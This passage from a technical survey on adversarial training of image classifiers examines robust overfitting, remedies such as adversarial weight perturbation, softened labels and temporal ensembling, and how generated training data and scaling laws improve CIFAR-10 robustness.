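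| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% | 84.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 76.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% | 77.0% |

(For early stopping, "final" is the checkpoint chosen on held-out images. The paper gives two different final results for the ℓ2 penalty, both of them well below early stopping.)

Without extra images, no remedy matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Combining these remedies with early stopping added at most 0.4 points (see the "best" column), and the ℓ1 penalty made the result worse.

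Weight penalties did not solve the problem at any strength. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, and strong ones removed it only by constraining the network so much that it did as badly on the training images as on new ones. Mixup worked better, since robust accuracy on test images kept improving during training, though erratically. But the final network's robust accuracy was no higher than the early peak of PGD training, and its clean accuracy was about five points lower than that of the early-stopped network.

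Extra unlabelled images were the exception, largely preventing the steady decline in robust accuracy. However, robust accuracy on the test images still varied by almost ten points between epochs, even after progress on the training images had levelled off. The average over the last epochs was therefore no better than early stopping, while the best checkpoint was 6.5 points better. These swings are too large to be measurement error on 10,000 test images, so the saved weights do differ in robustness. Choosing a checkpoint therefore still matters, but because of instability rather than overfitting. Later work used extra data to much greater effect.

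A newer method from Liu and colleagues gives more weight to training images with a high loss under attack, to allow for the difference between a limited training set and the full range of possible images. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, it reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 7.75 points to 3.36, and raised final robust accuracy from 45.16% to 48.58%. But its best checkpoint reached only 51.95%, compared with 52.91% for plain PGD training, so a method can narrow the gap between checkpoints and still be less robust than PGD with early stopping.

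### Telling robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting

Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which appears even on the training images but only under a stronger attack than the one used in training. Robust overfitting appears under the training attack itself, but only on new images.

A trainer can distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by running the PGD check of Wong and colleagues on held-out images as well as training images. If accuracy against PGD collapses on both sets, the problem is catastrophic overfitting, and training requires a better attack. If it falls only on the held-out images, the problem is robust overfitting, and an earlier checkpoint will be better.

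One-step training can suffer from either catastrophic or robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the step size of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues had recommended eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust overfitting remained. Robust accuracy on the test images gradually fell from 46.3% to 40.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.6%.

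## Why longer training lowers robustness on new images

Robust overfitting leaves a network far more robust on its training images than on new ones. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It ended with 84% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43% on attacked test images, a gap of 41 points. Ordinary training leaves a gap of less than ten points. Researchers disagree about whether the main cause is sharp curvature in the loss, memorisation of ambiguous images, or features that are robust only on the training images. Several remedies bring the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10 to within about a point of the best checkpoint from the same run, and make it more robust than the best checkpoint from plain PGD training.

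### Sharp loss around the weights

Wu and colleagues examined how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. They picked a random direction $d$, scaled it to the size of the network's filters, and plotted

$$\rho(w+\alpha d)$$

where ρ is the average training loss under PGD and α is the distance moved from the weights $w$. The landscape is sharp if the loss climbs steeply as α moves away from zero. They ran PGD again for every value of α. Earlier studies had reused adversarial examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss at the new ones, and had found no clear link to generalisation.

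The network was most robust at epoch 103, three epochs after the first cut in the learning rate. The loss landscape stayed flat until then and grew sharper afterwards, as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Other networks, datasets and learning-rate schedules showed the same pattern. TRADES, early stopping and training with extra unlabelled images each produced a flatter landscape and a smaller gap than running PGD training to the end.

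A common argument is that the width of a valley in the loss surface matters because new images give a slightly different surface from the training images. Weights at the bottom of a narrow valley can then end up high on its side, while weights in a wide valley stay near the bottom.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

To keep the landscape flat, Wu and colleagues attacked the weights as well as the images:

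$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\rho(w+v)$$

Here $v_l$ is the change to layer $l$, and γ limits its size relative to that layer's weights $w_l$. An absolute limit would not work, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged. For each batch, the default algorithm is:

```
x' ← PGD attack on x, using the weights w
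g ← gradient of the average loss on x' with respect to w
for each layer l:
    v_l ← step along g_l, of length at most γ · ‖w_l‖
h ← gradient of the average loss on x', computed at the weights w + v
w ← w − learning rate · h
```

The update applies the gradient at the perturbed weights to the original weights. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.1, which rises by $50v^2$ when a weight changes by $v$, and a flat minimum has a loss of 0.3, which rises by $0.5v^2$. Plain training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. If $v$ can be as large as 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.6 at the sharp minimum and 0.305 at the flat one, so weight perturbation favours the flat one.

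The extra gradient adds about 8% to the training time. These are the accuracies under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 in ℓ2:

| Dataset and norm | PGD, best | PGD, final | With weight perturbation, best | With weight perturbation, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
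| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |

In all six settings, the final checkpoint with weight perturbation was more robust than the best checkpoint without it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the drop in robustness from the best checkpoint to the final one shrank to less than a point. Weight perturbation was less successful on SVHN, where the drop under ℓ2 grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points because the best checkpoint improved more than the final one.

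The direction of the perturbation matters. Random changes to the weights had to be about 200 times as large to flatten the loss landscape by the same amount, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

But flatness alone does not make a network robust. Of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape but not the highest test robustness, because the network had reached only about 60% accuracy on attacked training images. Setting γ to 0.02 flattened the landscape more than smaller values did but lowered robustness on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that large weight perturbations reduce the best robust accuracy, and attributes the method's gains mainly to less overfitting. The table is consistent with this explanation for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where the final checkpoint gained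 10.3 points and the best checkpoint gained 2.6.

The success of weight perturbation does not prove that sharpness causes robust overfitting, because the perturbation also stops the network from fitting its training images so closely. Curvature elsewhere in the network may matter too. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by using activation functions with low curvature.

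### Averaged weights and softened labels

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined two other ways of smoothing in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. The first averages the network's weights during training, as *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) had proposed. The second, knowledge distillation, trains a network partly on the predictions of previously trained networks, called teachers.

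A teacher's predictions act as softened labels. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label. If a network gives an attacked image a 60% chance of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, a label of 100% cat produces a gradient of −0.4 for the cat score, and training keeps raising that score until the network is certain. If the teacher's label is 60% cat and 40% dog, the gradient is zero.

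Chen and colleagues report that the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five datasets. Dong, Xu and colleagues retested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021). Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.42% at the best checkpoint and 49.83% at the final one, compared with 47.74% and 41.84% for PGD training. Its final clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 85.26% compared with 84.82%.

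The softened labels may account for most of the benefit. Dong, Liu and Shang found that combining distillation with averaging did not consistently prevent robust overfitting when they changed the epoch at which averaging starts or how quickly old weights lose influence on the average. Distillation without averaging could prevent it if they tuned its settings well. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, also found that averaging raises robust accuracy, but the averaged weights still overfit more and more after the learning rate drops.

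During catastrophic overfitting, a running average of the weights can stay robust because the collapse takes only about a hundred batches. Robust overfitting continues for dozens of epochs, long enough for the average to lose robustness too. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) therefore blends the new weights with the previous ones after each epoch and continues training from the result. It gives the previous weights more influence as training goes on.

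### Memorising ambiguous images

Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that robust overfitting happens because the original labels are too confident, in which case softening them would help. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push them closer still or across it. A label of 100% for one class then no longer suits the attacked image. Early in training the network learns the easier images, but after the learning rate falls it also memorises the unsuitable labels, and its robustness on new images declines.

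They first tested whether networks can memorise attacked images by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A wide network trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. PGD training failed to fit the random labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable, but it succeeded when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked ones. Dropout, data augmentation and weight penalties hardly reduced memorisation with TRADES, which may help explain why Rice and colleagues found weight penalties so ineffective against robust overfitting.

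Random labels also provided a test of theories about generalisation, since a network that has memorised them cannot do well on new images. Three common measures of complexity, two based on the size of the network's weights and one on the curvature of the loss with respect to the image, could be lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels. The flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was a more reliable guide to generalisation, which supports Wu and colleagues' emphasis on it.

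To study ambiguous images, Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so the networks agreed on which of two images was harder about 92% of the time. This suggests that difficulty depends largely on the images. Robust overfitting also disappeared at small perturbation budgets, where an attack is less likely to make a label unsuitable. Both findings are consistent with the idea that memorising the hard images causes the decline, but neither shows that it does.

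Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's own predictions for each training image:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f(x_i)$$

Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. It adds to the PGD loss a multiple of the squared distance between this average, rescaled to sum to 1, and the prediction for the attacked image. If the network has been unsure about an image for many epochs, the penalty discourages it from suddenly becoming certain. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.44% at the best checkpoint to 50.61% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 46.61% to 38.24% for PGD training alone.

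Robustness seems to fall less when a method treats images individually. With standard label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack still fell 4.6 points between the best and final checkpoints. It fell 1.0 point with temporal ensembling and 1.1 points with co-teaching, in which two networks choose training images for each other to filter out doubtful labels. However, co-teaching's best checkpoint was a point less robust than temporal ensembling's.

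### Image content or perturbation

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, asked whether the decline comes from the images or from the perturbations added to them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and intervened at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting begins. They selected images whose loss under attack was below 1.5, meaning the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 22%. One run continued unchanged, another dropped these images, and another kept them but stopped attacking them.

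Dropping the low-loss images from training greatly reduced robust overfitting, but it remained severe when they were kept but not perturbed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary content of these images causes the overfitting. The experiment shows that robustness can decline even without perturbations on the low-loss images. However, every run still used PGD on the other images, and training on more clean images could lower robustness by itself.

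A further experiment points to an important role for the perturbations. Yu and colleagues varied the budget on low-loss images only, and then tested every network at 8/255 with AutoAttack:

| Budget on low-loss images | Best | Final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.17% | 36.61% | 86.71% |
| 8/255 | 47.74% | 41.42% | 83.87% |
| 16/255 | 49.11% | 46.24% | 76.84% |
| 24/255 | 46.86% | 44.63% | 72.71% |

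Larger perturbations reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 2.2 but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The network may overfit to the image content, but the perturbations strongly affect how much of that content it learns.

Yu and colleagues explain the decline in terms of robust and non-robust features. PGD adapts its perturbations to how the network currently handles each training image. As the network becomes better at classifying those images than new ones, some features survive attacks on the training set but not on the test set. They call these "non-effective features" and argue that robustness on new images falls once the network learns mainly from them. Stronger attacks remove such features from the training images.

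The theory also has to explain why opposite treatments of low-loss images both work. Some methods give these images less weight, while minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which Yu and others introduced in 2022, raises their loss. According to Yu and others, giving the images less weight reduces the influence of non-effective features, and raising their loss prevents the features from forming. But they do not measure these features directly. They use the share of low-loss images as a rough guide to how well the network has learned the training set, so the theory is hard to test separately from the remedies it is meant to explain.

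The measured benefit of their second remedy, which distorts low-loss images until few enough of them remain in each batch, depends on the attack used to test it. Moving from the mildest setting to the strictest raised the best accuracy under PGD from 52.17% to 55.99%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.77% to 45.18%.

### Learning rate and curvature

None of these explanations gives a formula for the jump in robust accuracy when the learning rate falls, or for the decline that follows. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2026) derived one from a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound applies to weights drawn at random from a distribution. Their expected loss on new images is at most their loss on the training images plus a penalty that depends on how far the distribution is from one fixed before training. Here the weights fluctuate because the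 training batches are chosen at random.

Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature of the robust training loss in direction $i$ of the weights, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the weights in that direction. Two terms of the bound do most of the explaining:

$$\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2\;-\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i\ln\sigma_i^2$$

where β is a positive constant. The first term is large when the weights fluctuate in sharply curved directions. Once the fluctuations have settled,

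$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{s_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

where η is the learning rate, κ is the momentum (the share of the previous update that carries over) and $s_i$ is the variance of the gradient between batches. The fluctuations can settle only if $\lambda_i$ is below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001.

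A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore soon makes the weights fluctuate less. The first term falls by a factor of about ten while the logarithmic term rises much more slowly, which corresponds to the jump in robust accuracy. The cut also raises the limit on curvature, and further training moves the weights into sharper regions. Xu and Zhang found that the largest curvatures quadrupled and the gradient variance doubled between epochs 100 and 150 of a CIFAR-10 run, while robust accuracy on test images declined.

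The curvature limit would also explain why Rice and colleagues saw overfitting on SVHN before any cut in the learning rate, since they started training there at 0.01. In ordinary training, by contrast, curvature fell almost to zero when the learning rate reached 0.001. Xu and Zhang prove that a sufficiently low adversarial loss requires high curvature in some directions, so adversarial training cannot end in a region that is flat in every direction.

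The derivation assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution and that a quadratic function bounds the loss locally. It also assumes that the gradient noise averages to zero and varies along the same directions as the curvature, and that the curvature stays fixed over short periods. The researchers tested the assumption about shared directions and found that it largely holds for the directions of sharpest curvature. They estimated the terms of the bound in at most 20 directions, though the network has millions of weights.

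The theory predicts the direction of the changes better than their size. With the measured increases, the formula's first term doubles or at most triples between epochs 100 and 150, so it is still no more than about a fifth of its value before the cut. The bound is also only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not show that this term is large enough to lower a network's robust accuracy by eight points.

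The estimates show that weight perturbation kept curvature and gradient noise low in late training. But other terms of the bound grew and the training loss stayed high, which suggests that the perturbation restrains the network too much. Xu and Zhang propose penalising curvature selectively, so that the network can keep the sharp directions needed for robustness.

### When overfitting is harmless

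In some settings, a network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* for a simplified vision transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each patch gets.

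In each artificial image, one patch contains a signal μ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise at right angles to it. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, where σ is the size of the noise and $d$ the number of values in a patch. The attacker can change each patch by up to τ in the ℓ2 norm. The proof also assumes a very large $d$, small starting weights, an attack that always finds the worst case, and full-batch training at a small, constant learning rate.

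If τ is small compared with the signal, and $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above some constant for $N$ training images, training reaches a robust loss close to zero and

$$\text{robust test error}\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore calls for four times as many images. The budget has a strong effect too. If the bound on clean error is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, an attack half as large as the signal raises the bound on robust error to $e^{-2}$, or 14%.

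At moderate budgets, attention stops learning and gives every patch nearly equal weight. The network then behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit harmlessly, but it needs a stronger signal or more images and takes longer to train. When τ is at least as large as the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues confirmed the trade-off between the number of images and the signal-to-noise ratio on artificial data with up to 22 training images. They reported consistent results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise. When there were too few images or too much noise, networks fitted the training set without becoming robust on new images.

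The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, so it does not cover what happens when the rate is cut. It also bounds the error only at the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint could still be better. In its data, the label always matches the signal and the attacker cannot erase the signal within the permitted budgets, so the ambiguous images that Dong, Xu and colleagues blame for robust overfitting do not occur. Overfitting is also not harmless in every model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hao and Zhang in which linear regression and a related model of very wide networks become less robust as they fit noisy data.

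### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Sharp curvature and memorisation may be two aspects of the same process. A network fits hard images last, and Xu and Zhang's proof implies that fitting attacked images closely enough requires high curvature. Softened labels remove the pressure to fit the hard images, while weight perturbation penalises fitting them where the loss curves sharply. The success of either remedy is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other. Yu and colleagues count weight perturbation as support for their own theory because it weakens the network's fit to the training set.

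The studies disagree most clearly about which training images cause the decline in robustness. Dong, Xu and colleagues blame images with a high loss, but Yu and colleagues prevented the decline by dropping images with a low loss. Both could be right if the low-loss group changes during training, since an ambiguous image has a high loss before the network memorises it and a low loss afterwards. Tracking the loss of individual images through the learning-rate cut would test this.

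The remedies are easier to compare. These are accuracies under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from two studies whose PGD baselines nearly agree:

| Study | Training | Best | Final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | PGD | 47.74% | 41.84% | 84.82% |
| | Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 85.16% |
| | Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 85.26% |
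| | Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 82.79% |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD | 48.09% | 42.01% | 84.11% |
| | Weight perturbation | 50.12% | 49.85% | 81.61% |
| | MLCAT | 50.54% | 50.46% | 82.26% |

Every remedy except label smoothing makes the final checkpoint more robust than the best one from plain PGD training. Every remedy's final checkpoint is still less robust than its own best one, though with MLCAT the difference is only 0.08 points here and 0.12 points on a wider network. Distillation with weight averaging has the highest clean accuracy, and its final robust accuracy is within 0.7 points of MLCAT's. Early stopping on CIFAR-10 therefore adds less than a point of robust accuracy with the strongest remedies, compared with about six points with plain PGD training.

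## Extra data, larger models and the place of early stopping by 2026

Remedies such as weight perturbation keep a network from losing robustness late in training, but a small CIFAR-10 network still reaches only about 50% robust accuracy with them. Extra training images and larger networks have raised robust accuracy much further. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, PGD training with early stopping scored 53% in 2020, and the best network of 2025 scored 75%. Most of the extra images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Early stopping can still add about nine points when training uses only the original 50,000 images, but it hardly matters with enough extra images because the final checkpoint is then as robust as the best one.

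### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one, even in a very simple problem. Each example consists of $d$ numbers and belongs to class $y$ = 1 or −1. The numbers are normally distributed with mean vector $y\theta$ and standard deviation σ. A typical entry of θ has size 1, while σ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so each number can be mostly noise.

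One labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier uses $w = yx$ as its weights and predicts the label of a new example $x'$ from the sign of $w\cdot x'$. The signal adds up over all $d$ coordinates, while the noise largely cancels out.

An attacker lowers this score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as FGSM does with logistic regression. The noise in the weights no longer cancels, because the reduction depends on the absolute size of each weight. Suppose $d$ is 150,528 (the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph), every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 9.85 and ε is 0.25. With one training example, the correct class has an average score of about 150,500, and the attack lowers it by about 297,000, so it nearly always succeeds. Averaging $yx$ over 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight to a fifth. The attack then lowers the score by about 67,000 and nearly always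 fails.

The number of examples $n$ therefore has to grow with the noise. Schmidt and colleagues showed that, for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the number needed satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Doubling the budget calls for about four times as many examples, and quadrupling the number of pixel values for about twice as many. The lower bound holds for every learning method. With fewer examples, robust accuracy is hardly better than guessing.

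How much extra data robustness requires depends on the problem. In a second model, where every input value is 1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first applies a threshold to each value does not. Schmidt and colleagues designed this model to resemble MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. The PGD-trained MNIST network of 2017 had learned such thresholds.

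CIFAR-10 looked more like the first model. A wide network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Two years before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small.

### Unlabelled images

Extra images don't need human labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack. Like the second term of the TRADES loss, the second part needs no labels.

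Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that unlabelled examples close the gap in the Gaussian problem above. One labelled example gives a classifier that is right 99% of the time, and this classifier can label the unlabelled examples. If 1% of those labels are wrong, the signal in the average shrinks by only about 2%.

They then added 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to CIFAR-10. Their network, a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width), has 59.53% robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard. The larger WideResNet-34-20 that Rice and colleagues trained with early stopping but without extra images has 53.42%.

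Extra images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, unlabelled images raised robustness by 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gain from labelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

Comparing two WideResNet-70-16s from the same 2020 paper gives a cleaner estimate of the benefit of extra data. On RobustBench, the one trained without extra data scores 57.14% and the one trained with it scores 65.87%. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes problems in which a larger training set lowers a robust model's accuracy on clean images.

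### Augmentation with weight averaging

Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup, which alter or blend the training images, could not replace early stopping. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues made these kinds of augmentation useful by combining them with weight averaging. Averaging helps most when there is little robust overfitting, and augmentation reduces that overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the benefit to an ensemble effect, since the weights from different epochs have about the same overall accuracy but misclassify different images.

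Without extra images, combining data augmentation with weight averaging raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.20% to 60.07%. The augmentations that worked included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. In an earlier paper from the same team, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), weight averaging added as much as 5.79 points when used with mixup.

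The team also tried a million generated images, which raised the same network's score to 64.20%, still below the 66.56% from real extra images.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in small steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the 2021 training method almost unchanged but switched to a newer diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. The same design had reached 66.11% robust accuracy with 100 million images from an older generator, so the quality of the images mattered more than their number.

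The new generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the improvement came without outside photographs. It was also larger than what earlier networks had gained from real ones.

Wang and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. They varied the number of denoising steps and, for each setting, trained a WideResNet-28-10 on a million generated images. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Ten steps gave 2.5 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.35%. With these images available, CutMix augmentation no longer helped, reaching 62.81% compared with 63.35% for ordinary cropping and flipping.

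Generated images help less when the generator was trained on little data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained on that dataset alone raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. The same number of images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images.

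### How extra data closes the checkpoint gap

Wang and colleagues also measured how robust overfitting changes with the amount of generated data. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs in each case and chose the best checkpoint with a 40-step PGD attack on held-out images. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
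| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

The gap nearly closes at 200,000 images, four times the size of the original training set, and is gone at 500,000. The best epoch also moves from the first quarter of training to the end.

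Repetition probably explains much of this. Each epoch used 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, so a whole run used 14 million generated ones. With 100,000 available, the network saw each about 140 times, and with 500,000, 28 times. With 50 million, it never saw most of them. As the dataset grew, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on test images, which also suggests that the network was memorising less.

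Longer training becomes useful again when generated images are added. Without them, extending the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, extending it from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%, and the final checkpoint was within 0.01 percentage points of that.

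The computation is considerable. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, 2,000 epochs with the WideResNet-70-16 take almost two weeks on eight A100 GPUs.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, mostly using each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

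$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, as $1.2575-0.7496\,L$.

The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving both takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, or roughly 370 times as much computation. The last term doesn't shrink with more weights or images, so even with unlimited amounts of both, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy about 90%. Worse images raise the last term. For the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65, the fitted values give a maximum accuracy of about 84%.

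The formula also gives the best balance between network size and data for a given amount of computation. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network was too large for its training data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many weights, and reached 71.59%.

Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 500 million generated samples, 300 million of them unique, mixed with original images. Another network, trained without original images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

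Getting close to the ceiling would be impractical. Matching people on this test would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations even with perfect training images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The study's best run took about 10²¹ operations.

These predictions apply to WideResNets and one training recipe. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-L/2, a vision transformer with 302 million weights. It reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy, beating the larger WideResNet-94-16. Both networks processed about 500 million training samples, but the transformer had only 50 million unique generated images, of slightly lower quality.

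The network's design therefore matters as well as its size. The transformer team also used a different optimiser, but that change improved a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.1 points, so it doesn't explain the transformer's lead over WideResNets.

### When people misread the image too

Because of the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether some attacked images no longer showed their original class. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and were right only 64% of the time on average. If people classified the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

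They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters named its class, or one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most raters and the network chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

A fixed perturbation budget is meant to leave an image's true class unchanged. At 8/255 this assumption fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, at least when the attack targets a very robust network, so even a classifier that agreed with people on every image could not score 100%. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which leaves the network about 17 percentage points behind.

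Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from the benchmark and call for attacks that preserve the class. Removal would be hard to standardise because attacks on different networks produce different images. The 90% estimate for people is also uncertain because it comes from only three raters on one team. These raters misread more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, so some of the human error comes from small, unclear photographs rather than from the attack.

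A ceiling of 90% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, far enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. An attacked horse may look like a dog to people and still be only 0.03 from the original horse and at least 0.18 from every real dog in the training set. A classifier could in principle use these distances to recover the original label. But the human study shows that people would sometimes no longer give the image that label, so a perfect benchmark score would not mean human-like perception.

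Invalid images can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that ten-step PGD, the attack they trained on, turned into something between a horse and a dog. Dong, Xu and colleagues blame such ambiguous images for robust overfitting.

### The leading models in 2026

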